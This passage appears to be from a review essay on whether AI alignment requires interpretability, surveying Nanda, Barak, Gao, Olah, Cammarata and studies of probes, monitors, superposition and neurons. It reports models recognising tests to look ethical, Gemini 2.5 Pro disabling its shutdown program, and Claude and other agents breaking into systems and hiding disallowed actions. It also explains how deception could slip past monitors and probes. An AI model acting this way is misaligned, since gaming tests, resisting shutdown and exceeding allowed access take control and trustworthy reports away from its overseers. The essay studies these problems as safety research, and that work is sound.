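| Developers to produce aligned systems reliably | A training method that reliably works without anybody looking inside |
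| Anybody to know that a system is aligned | Good enough grounds for trust from another source |
| Deployment to be acceptable | A case in which running an opaque system is worth the risk |

The first claim is false if an aligned but opaque system is possible, as the robot with the scrambled table suggests. None of these authors relies on it. *Interpretability as Alignment*, by Sengupta and colleagues, treats interpretability as a means to alignment, although its title seems to endorse the claim. The opposite case, a misaligned system that people can read, shows that interpretability is not sufficient for alignment. It has no bearing on the four claims, which are only that interpretability is necessary.

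Hubinger makes the second claim, and so do Sengupta and colleagues when they call transparency a requirement for building aligned systems. Amodei comes close to it, since the cycle of scanning and treatment is a way of producing aligned models, but he says that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. The possibility of an aligned but opaque system does not refute this claim, because developers might produce one by luck and still have no reliable method. Whether they need interpretability depends on what training usually produces without it. If Wheaton is right, developers would usually avoid deceptive alignment anyway, although their systems could still be misaligned in other ways. They would usually fail to avoid it if Hubinger is right, and the tests would not reveal the failure.

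The argument from identical behaviour mainly supports the third claim. Amodei relies on it when he says that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deceit, and Sengupta and colleagues do when they say that people need interpretability to audit and trust a system. The claim is compatible with an aligned but opaque system, because the system could be aligned without anybody knowing. But the claim is too strong. Santos-Grueiro concludes that people need some information beyond a system's inputs and outputs, and an explanation of its internals is only one kind. Other kinds include a proof that covers every input and knowledge of how training usually turns out, which is part of Anthropic's case for its own models. The theorem also rules out only certainty about which system people have, so they could still have good reasons to think that one is much more probable than the other. Interpretability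 might not provide certainty either, and Neel Nanda replied to Amodei that it will not reliably find deceptive AI.

A weaker version of the third claim still holds. If a system can recognise its tests, people need evidence of its alignment that does not depend on how it behaves in them. Nobody has a proof of alignment for a superintelligence that advises on everything, and experience with weaker predecessors may not carry over to it. Interpretability might then be the best source of such evidence, though not the only possible one.

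Amodei makes the fourth claim most directly, though in a mild form. He objects to total ignorance of how powerful systems work, and says that every advance in interpretability improves the odds, so partial understanding could be enough for him. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it could be right even if the system happened to be aligned, just as driving blindfolded is reckless even when nobody gets hurt. How much risk is acceptable also depends on what the system is for. A 2.2 per cent chance of hidden deception might be tolerable in a program that recommends films but not in one that commands an army. Refusing to deploy a system can also do harm. If the health ministry had switched off its opaque but aligned adviser, more people would have died.

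Anybody who accepts the fourth claim needs interpretability to advance faster or AI to advance more slowly. In 2025 Amodei put most of his hope in faster progress on interpretability. He suggested that democracies might use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to make interpretability more solid, but doubted that even companies within those countries would slow down against market pressure. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for developers to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

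## The views that interpretability helps, or is not needed

People who deny that alignment requires interpretability do so for two different reasons. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, regards looking inside models as one imperfect safeguard among several, and thinks developers should use every safeguard they can get. Barak thinks developers could make AI safe without relying on interpretability, though he considers it useful. Nanda doubts that any method now in sight will make safeguards against a superintelligence highly reliable, while Barak hopes that developers can achieve whatever level of reliability the stakes require.

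### Why interpretability might miss a deceptive model

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. In his 2025 reply to Amodei, he still accepts that faking internal processes seems harder than faking good behaviour. But he thinks people who argue this way demand a rigour from black-box methods that interpretability could not supply either, and he gives several reasons for expecting it to fall short.

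Interpretability tools miss some of what a network represents. A network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call *superposition*. Software that tries to separate the concepts reproduces the network's activations only approximately, and nobody knows what the error contains. Researchers can also misread the concepts they do find. They have no known correct answers to check against, so they rely on indirect measures of varying quality.

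Models also seem to contain many special-case rules and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are part of the cleaner structure, but he can't be sure. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. He thinks researchers can extend the methods to larger models, probably with a lot of help from AI, but the AI's mistakes would be another source of error.

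Proving that something is absent is harder still. Suppose a model uses a billion concepts, Amodei's guess for even a small model, and researchers have correctly explained 99.99 per cent of them. That leaves 100,000 unexplained, and a plan to deceive might need only a handful of those. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't read it with their tools.

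Some of these difficulties may lessen as the field matures, since better software could reduce the errors and researchers could work on larger models. Two others matter most for a superintelligence. Researchers could not show that something is absent from a model until they could explain almost all of it, and deliberate concealment would probably get worse as models became more capable.

Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast. He says he cannot predict what huge numbers of AIs doing research might achieve, and mentions that they could inspect every feature of a model in detail. That is easier to imagine now that Claude has reviewed millions of transcripts for Anthropic. But if people can't check the AIs' explanations, they need some other reason to believe them.

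He is almost as pessimistic about black-box methods, although he thinks some tricks could strengthen them. Testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have already concluded that it isn't being tested. They could also ask many copies of the model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers. For a superintelligence, he sees three options: not building it, relying on weaker AI systems to find better methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and accepting the risk. He thinks much of the value of today's methods lies in the period before superintelligence, when AI systems may already be dangerous but are still much easier to check.

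### A weak signal with different errors

An unreliable method can still be worth adding if it fails in different cases from the methods developers already have. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and catches 90 of every 100 acts of sabotage, and the developers can afford one more monitor. They could buy one that reads the same text and catches 92 on its own, but the eight acts it misses are all among the ten that the first monitor misses, so the two together would miss eight.

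They could instead buy a *probe*, a simple detector that looks for a known pattern in the activations. It catches only 60 of the 100 acts on its own, but it is as likely to catch the acts that the reader misses as any others. It would therefore catch six of the remaining ten, leaving four. This makes the probe the better purchase even though it is the weaker tool, provided that its false alarms are not too burdensome.

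Nanda also suggests running a cheap probe on everything and using an expensive monitor only when the probe fires. This saves money but can let more sabotage through, because the monitor never checks anything the probe has missed. With the figures above, the pair would catch only 54 of every 100 acts. Developers who use a probe this way have to set it to fire on even weak signs of sabotage.

The Mythos 5 investigation offers a little evidence that the errors can differ. Descriptions of the model's activations sometimes conflicted with its written claim that its environment was simulated. A monitor that read only the text would have missed the conflict, although Anthropic considered the descriptions weak evidence.

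In 2025 Nanda would have prioritized monitoring written reasoning over interpretability for early powerful systems. He expected a model working at the limit of its ability to need written intermediate steps, which would give it a reason to put important information where people could read it. That assumption is now more doubtful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make interpretability more valuable as a supplement to monitoring, though not more reliable.

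### Why two teams stopped trying to explain everything

Nanda's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled when large models reasoned at length and took many actions in complicated environments, which was the behaviour that now mattered most.

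The team learned an important lesson from sparse autoencoders, tools that pick out recurring patterns in activations. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activation readable. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations and how few patterns they needed to do so. The scores improved, but nobody could tell from a given score how well people understood the model.

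The team had predicted that a detector built from readable patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector. In practical tests, it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. For example, they helped researchers extract a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model.

The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team identified a pattern in the activations that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model worked. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple subtraction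 worked better than more complicated methods.

The 8 per cent figure isn't definitive, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Still, the behavioural tests had given a badly misleading answer, and researchers used interpretability to improve the tests without understanding most of the model. People who treat interpretability and behavioural testing as rivals will tend to overlook this use.

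Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told the model that the computer would shut it down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down". Its written reasoning suggested it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. After the team told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

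By changing the instructions, the team tested the explanation rather than taking the model's reasoning at face value, as Anthropic had in its first account of the break-ins. But an alarming incident with an innocent explanation is an easy case for black-box methods. A model that resisted shutdown for a hidden reason might also have complied once it noticed that people were checking.

DeepMind's team still wants to learn how to tell confusion from real misalignment and how to draw out a model's hidden goals. Its members disagree about how much effort to put into open-ended research with no immediate use, but they agree that part of the field should do it. They concede that they cannot rule out success for the more ambitious aims.

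Anthropic's change, which Lindsey described a year later, came more from urgent demand. Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone had to find out what the models had been thinking and what had influenced their decisions. The team now puts much of its effort into these investigations. It also wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words, and to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of description, without insisting on breaking everything down into its smallest parts.

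The tool that produced the descriptions of Mythos 5's activations is an example of this partial approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of a language model. One copy translates an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

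The procedure does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means. Such checks can be enough for an investigation, where good leads are useful even if some turn out to be wrong. Simple tools can also be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as detectors trained on labelled examples.

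Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". The two teams' decisions show what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon, but they are weaker evidence about what could be possible in ten years.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding a model. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares partial methods to finding a bug by having a program print a few values as it runs. Each run gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program directly and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. It would help when two explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to tell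 apart from outside, for example when judging whether the model is scheming.

Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful when AI changes. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until it works does not know when it will break again. Developers who knew why an alignment method worked could better judge whether it would work on a new kind of system, or at least expect some warning before it failed. This matters for superintelligence because its developers would be relying on methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

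Interpretability research has made some progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model performs one simple task. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the explanation in a day. But these results come from new models that the team trains to be simple inside. Gao guesses that the approach could extend to existing models.

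Researchers can test an explanation of a model by replacing part of the model's activity with what the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still works as well. On the strictest tests of this kind that Gao and others can devise, every existing technique scores exactly zero. Gao sees these tests as a useful yardstick for progress and admits that full understanding may be impossible.

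One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Heuristic arguments might be good enough, the reader wrote, but then the ambitious approach starts to look much like the pragmatic one.

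Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that partial tools are of limited use because training or selecting models against a warning sign encourages concealment. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. This reader thought promising approaches could need ten years and a lot of AI labour.

That argument seems right about where partial tools are weakest, but it doesn't establish that full understanding will arrive in time or that developers need it. It also doesn't conflict much with the DeepMind team's position. The two sides mostly disagree about how many researchers should work toward full understanding, and a field with several well-funded teams can do that while also developing partial tools.

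### Barak's alternative

Doubts that interpretability would reduce AI risk predate these changes of strategy. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that most of the proposed benefits of interpretability were implausible or that simpler methods would achieve them better. He also worried that the field was attracting too large a share of new safety researchers. DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders partly supports his argument. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is evidence against it, because a simple internal method exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed.

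Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. It isn't sufficient because people can understand a system and still fail to correct it, as with the ministry's program that minimised recorded deaths. It isn't necessary, he says, because people already use technical specifications, regulations and contracts to align companies and software they don't completely understand.

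Barak's plan relies on detailed specifications, systems that comply with them even under attack, and extensive monitoring. He quotes a former colleague's remark that a house escapes burglary because of its alarm, not its lock. Someone trying to get dangerous help from an AI system needs to get past its refusals only once but must avoid detection every time. Barak also wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety. He says nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable or robust enough, so this alternative to interpretability is also unfinished.

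He treats alignment as one of an AI system's capabilities. This helps his case, because developers clearly don't need to understand a network to make it capable. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, though they add that understanding a network would improve what people can do with it. If alignment is a capability like translation or programming, perhaps developers can train it the same way. But unlike a model that can't translate, which will fail a translation test, a misaligned model may pass an alignment test because it has learned what the testers want.

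### Whether readable explanations are unreliable

Barak suspects that the concepts and algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy. If so, people have to choose between an explanation they can read and one that describes the system correctly in, say, 99.999 per cent of cases. He thinks reliability matters more for safety.

To see how the trade-off could arise, suppose one rule correctly describes when a model refuses a request in 90 per cent of cases. The other cases depend on many small exceptions, and each time researchers want to make a tenth as many errors, they need ten times as many rules:

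| Rules in the explanation | Cases it describes correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 99.999% |

Anyone can understand the single rule, but it is wrong one time in ten. Nobody could keep all 10,000 in mind.

Not every system has to be like this. One short rule described the good robot perfectly, and Gao's results suggest that training small models differently can make them tidier. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's behaviour would have a short description. A short description of its goals might be enough, even if its knowledge of chemistry or tax law couldn't be described briefly.

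Preferring the reliable description would again leave developers depending on a track record, which has the same limits as the ministry's ten years of good advice. They can measure that the description is right in 99.999 per cent of the cases they have tried, but they can't read it to work out whether it will hold in new ones. A less accurate explanation that people understood might at least suggest where it would fail.

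Barak still sees uses for explanations that are less reliable than this. Developers could use them to check whether one training method produces more deception than another. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If 10 per cent of a model's answers are deceptive, the detector flags 10.5 per cent of all its answers. If another training method reduces the share of deceptive answers to 2 per cent, the detector flags 6.1 per cent. Over 10,000 answers from each model, the difference would be obvious, even though only about one in five of the second model's flagged answers would be deceptive.

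The comparison is valid only if the detector works equally well on both models. If the second training method had taught the model to hide deception from the detector, the detector would find less deception even if the model were just as deceptive. Barak also thinks that interpretability could speed up other safety research and increase public trust, and concedes that it may turn out to be necessary.

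### People, companies and software

Barak is right that people trust many things they don't completely understand. Whether this extends to a superintelligence depends on why they trust those things and whether the same reasons would apply.

A patient knows roughly what a surgeon wants and fears, partly because both have human bodies and grew up among other humans. People rely on this shared background whenever they infer a motive from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour alone is not enough. A language model learns from human writing, and Barak observes that current models are already quite good at simulating ordinary people. Models can also have familiar human faults, as when the ones that broke into real systems explained away inconvenient evidence. But a model could simulate a person without wanting what that person wants, as an actor can with a character,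 and a superintelligence might be much less like us than current models are.

Companies are also protected by the limited power of each employee. A dishonest accountant can ruin a firm, but has to sleep, can be in only one place and may need accomplices who talk. An AI system can run as thousands of copies with the same flaw, and they may work together, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Barak answers that aligned AI systems should be powerful enough to contain a misaligned one. His comparison with companies therefore depends on his separate argument that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence.

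Courts and sanctions also restrain companies and their managers, since breaking a contract costs money and fraud can lead to prison. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are shutdown and retraining, which work only while the system is too weak to prevent them. The system might also not care about either. Courts could still punish its developers, which would give them more reason to be careful but wouldn't change what the system was trying to do.

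The Volkswagen case shows the strength and the limits of these supports. From about 2009 the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, without reading any code. Courts imposed large penalties, and some of those responsible went to prison, but Volkswagen had already sold about 11 million of the cars. The public could recover from that, but perhaps not from a superintelligence that behaved well until it could take control.

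Companies are also less opaque than the comparison suggests. Auditors inspect their accounts, courts can demand their emails, and employees sometimes report wrongdoing. Programmers can read most software one part at a time, even if nobody understands all of it. The comparison refutes the claim that people can align only what they completely understand, but it gives much less support to trusting something that nobody can inspect.

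Barak may not be asking for that. He compares superhuman AI to doctors, lawyers and other experts whom people trust partly for following codes of conduct, and he says trust in AI will require "legibility in their decisions". He can accept a ministry adviser whose mechanism is opaque, but he wants its decisions to be readable. An adviser with opaque concepts might be unable to meet this condition, however well it behaved.

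Building trustworthy institutions also takes time. Barak notes that only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but that it took 50 years to reduce deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. That is a tenfold improvement about every 25 years, in an industry that could investigate each crash and try again. He says that AI won't have 50 years, and that it can go wrong in many more ways than a flight can.

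### The two mixed cases

If Nanda is right, the ministry's aligned but opaque adviser could exist, but nobody could be 99.9 per cent sure that they had one. The ministry could reduce the risk by combining behavioural tests, probes and monitoring, each of which would make the adviser slightly less opaque, but it would still have to decide whether to accept the risk that remained. His approach would help most with a misaligned but interpretable system, because finding a plan to deceive is much more informative than failing to find one. He would worry more about a system that people could *mostly* interpret, if a plan to deceive was in the part they couldn't.

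For Barak, an aligned but opaque superintelligence could be an ordinary success, like a well-run company, as long as it complied with its specification and people could follow its decisions. He would presumably choose it over a more interpretable system that complied less reliably. If a superintelligence were misaligned but interpretable, people might detect its plans sooner, which Barak would value, but they would also need enough power to stop it.

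The two positions would differ most clearly if interpretability research failed. Nanda's approach would lose a safeguard just as written reasoning was becoming less dependable as a safeguard. Barak's plan could go ahead, but the case for trusting the system would depend on tests and monitors that a superintelligence might be able to recognise.

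## Whether people can understand a system more capable than themselves

Amodei's scan, Nanda's layered safeguards and Barak's demand for legible decisions all depend on people understanding something about a system far more capable than they are. If people can't, only two of the four combinations remain, because any superintelligence would be opaque, whether aligned or misaligned. A misaligned one would give no readable warning. Anyone who also opposes deploying opaque systems would have to rule out superintelligence.

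People might fail to understand a system more capable than themselves because its concepts are strange to them, as human concepts were to Conitzer's ants. Or they might understand every concept but be unable to follow how the system combines millions of them. In either case, they might still be able to tell what the system's goal is.

### Olah's conjecture

In the 2019 conversations that Hubinger wrote up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah sketched a curve showing how interpretability might change as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, a single number gives each input's effect on the output. Somewhat larger networks are much harder to understand. Olah suspected that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations instead.

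Better networks are clearer because they have room for the real concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected this improvement to continue until networks reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly "alien".

Olah was also unusually optimistic about how complete an explanation could be. He compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Programmers can work through any part of the kernel, but none keeps all of it in mind. The length of an explanation is therefore a separate obstacle from alien concepts, and it could become serious in systems well below human level.

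Hubinger thought that the fall at the end of the curve might come from assuming an unaided human reader. For a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off. This fits the definition of interpretability as relative to a reader's tools, but whether people understand more depends on what the assistants do. People understand more if the assistants translate an alien concept into terms people can learn and test, but not if the assistants only report that the system is safe.

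Olah based the rising part of the curve on image networks and had no superhuman general system to test the falling part on. Chess offers a partial test, because chess programs have long been better than the best human players.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked and then tried to teach them to people. They worked in four stages:

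1. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and searched for the simplest directions that could account for AlphaZero's planned sequences of moves.
2. They compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept only concepts containing information that the human games lacked.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI agent that did not have it, and kept those that helped the agent to play as the concept recommends.
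4. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

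Any strong player already knows the individual ideas in that plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans learn habits about which ideas belong in which positions, whereas AlphaZero taught itself without them. If much superhuman ability consists of combining known ideas in unfamiliar ways, people could learn a good deal of it.

The study shows that some superhuman concepts are learnable, but not what proportion are. Its search could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and the third stage discarded every concept that another AI agent could not learn. The pupils were also among the best chess players alive. A health ministry official has no comparable expertise in whatever a superintelligence is thinking about, and perhaps nobody does. Chess players can also see the whole board, know the goal, and can check their answers with a stronger program.

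A player can find the right move without fully understanding why it is right. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they did understand and appreciate AlphaZero's plans, which is encouraging, but comments from four people are weak evidence.

Hubinger describes a use for this kind of study that would partly avoid having to trust a superintelligence. People could train a network only to make predictions, inspect it to see what it had learned about the world, and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah called this a *microscope AI* and generally agreed that it would be unlikely to compete with systems that act on their own. It would also be limited to knowledge that humans could absorb.

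### Whether more capable vision models are clearer

The rising part of Olah's curve predicts that people will find better networks easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six image models. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which had more general training and serve as a base for many tasks.

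Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to pick out patterns, or features, in each model's activations. For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, while others described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

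| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Confidence in descriptions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, although they classified images better. People were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately.

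Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are uncorrelated, which is a little too strong for a study of six models. With so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 or below about −0.8 to be statistically significant. The clicking score had a correlation of −0.48 with accuracy at classifying images, −0.54 with accuracy at dividing them into regions, and 0.12 with accuracy at telling which parts belong to the same object. These figures are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate decline in interpretability, but they don't support the idea that networks become easier to interpret as they improve.

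One possible explanation is that the foundation models have developed what Colin and colleagues call "superhuman features", which work well but make little sense to a human observer. That would resemble the falling part of Olah's curve. But the best predictor of a high clicking score was how *local* a feature was, meaning how concentrated its activity was in one part of the picture (a correlation of 0.91). DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, was both one of the most capable models and one of the more interpretable foundation models. Some of the opacity may therefore come from a training choice that developers could change.

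The participants were also members of the public who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole task. Their results could show what people grasp quickly, whereas the grandmasters' results showed what experts can learn with teaching. A feature that baffles members of the public might be quite clear to a specialist after a week.

### How a network could hide concepts among its neurons

The largest recent dispute about the limits of interpretability concerns *neurons*, the individual units of a network. In a language model, each neuron computes one number for each token (a word or part of a word) and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. If each neuron stood for one concept, people could interpret a model by labelling its neurons.

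Early researchers found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are *polysemantic*, and the usual explanation has been *superposition*, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) reproduced the effect in very small networks.

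A network with two neurons can store three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the three rows are arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that concept's row and adds the results. When only a cat is present, the check gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others, and the layer can ignore anything below zero. A cat and a car together give 0.5 each and −1 for "boat", so the layer still detects the right two concepts. But if all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing, so the arrangement works only because the concepts rarely occur together.

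A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another, but no single neuron has a definite meaning. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle would work equally well, so a reader learns almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron. Researchers then have to study a sparse autoencoder's approximation instead of the network itself.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have no more concepts than neurons and still spread each concept over several neurons.

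### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped Olah study InceptionV1. At first they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons.

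Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which divided into neurons for particular cars in larger networks. Lack of capacity did not make the small networks combine unrelated concepts, which counts against Olah's explanation of why weak networks are messy.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each side, or *pole*, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7 per cent have two related jobs; and nobody yet understands the other 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model interpretable, even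 on its most generous measure.

Cammarata argues that many neurons look polysemantic because they grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these patterns were unrelated.

The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

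A companion paper provides more formal tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied and tested the descriptions in three ways:

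- A second AI model used them to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Agents used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

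These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds right, but random text is an easy comparison. A description of a Colorado neuron might pass that comparison without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. The descriptions are also most precise for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions independently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In one model, a single neuron helped to answer questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author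 of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron added "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, though Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an old architecture. A more general limitation is that neurons are only one part of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't use superposition but thinks the residual stream does something like it, because the need for compression is much greater there. If so, people could understand what each neuron adds to the residual stream and still have trouble understanding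 the stream as a whole.

### Naming the parts and predicting the whole

MIT Technology Review reported reactions to Cammarata's essay in *"We were looking at it wrong"* (October 2026), summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who had worked on the CoinRun agent, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

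Ninety per cent of neurons could have one main job while researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a model, because the two figures measure different things. Labelling neurons is like looking up every word in a physics textbook. A person who did that might still be unable to solve any of the exercises. To predict what a model will do, people also have to know how its neurons interact, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

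The amount of computation a person would have to follow seems to grow with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active to stop their prediction error rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use a mixture of experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

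At one description per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the descriptions of 286,000 neurons, and this would cover a single token. Those neurons also form about 41 billion pairs, and the two neurons in any pair might interact. AI assistants could read the descriptions instead, but their summary might omit what mattered.

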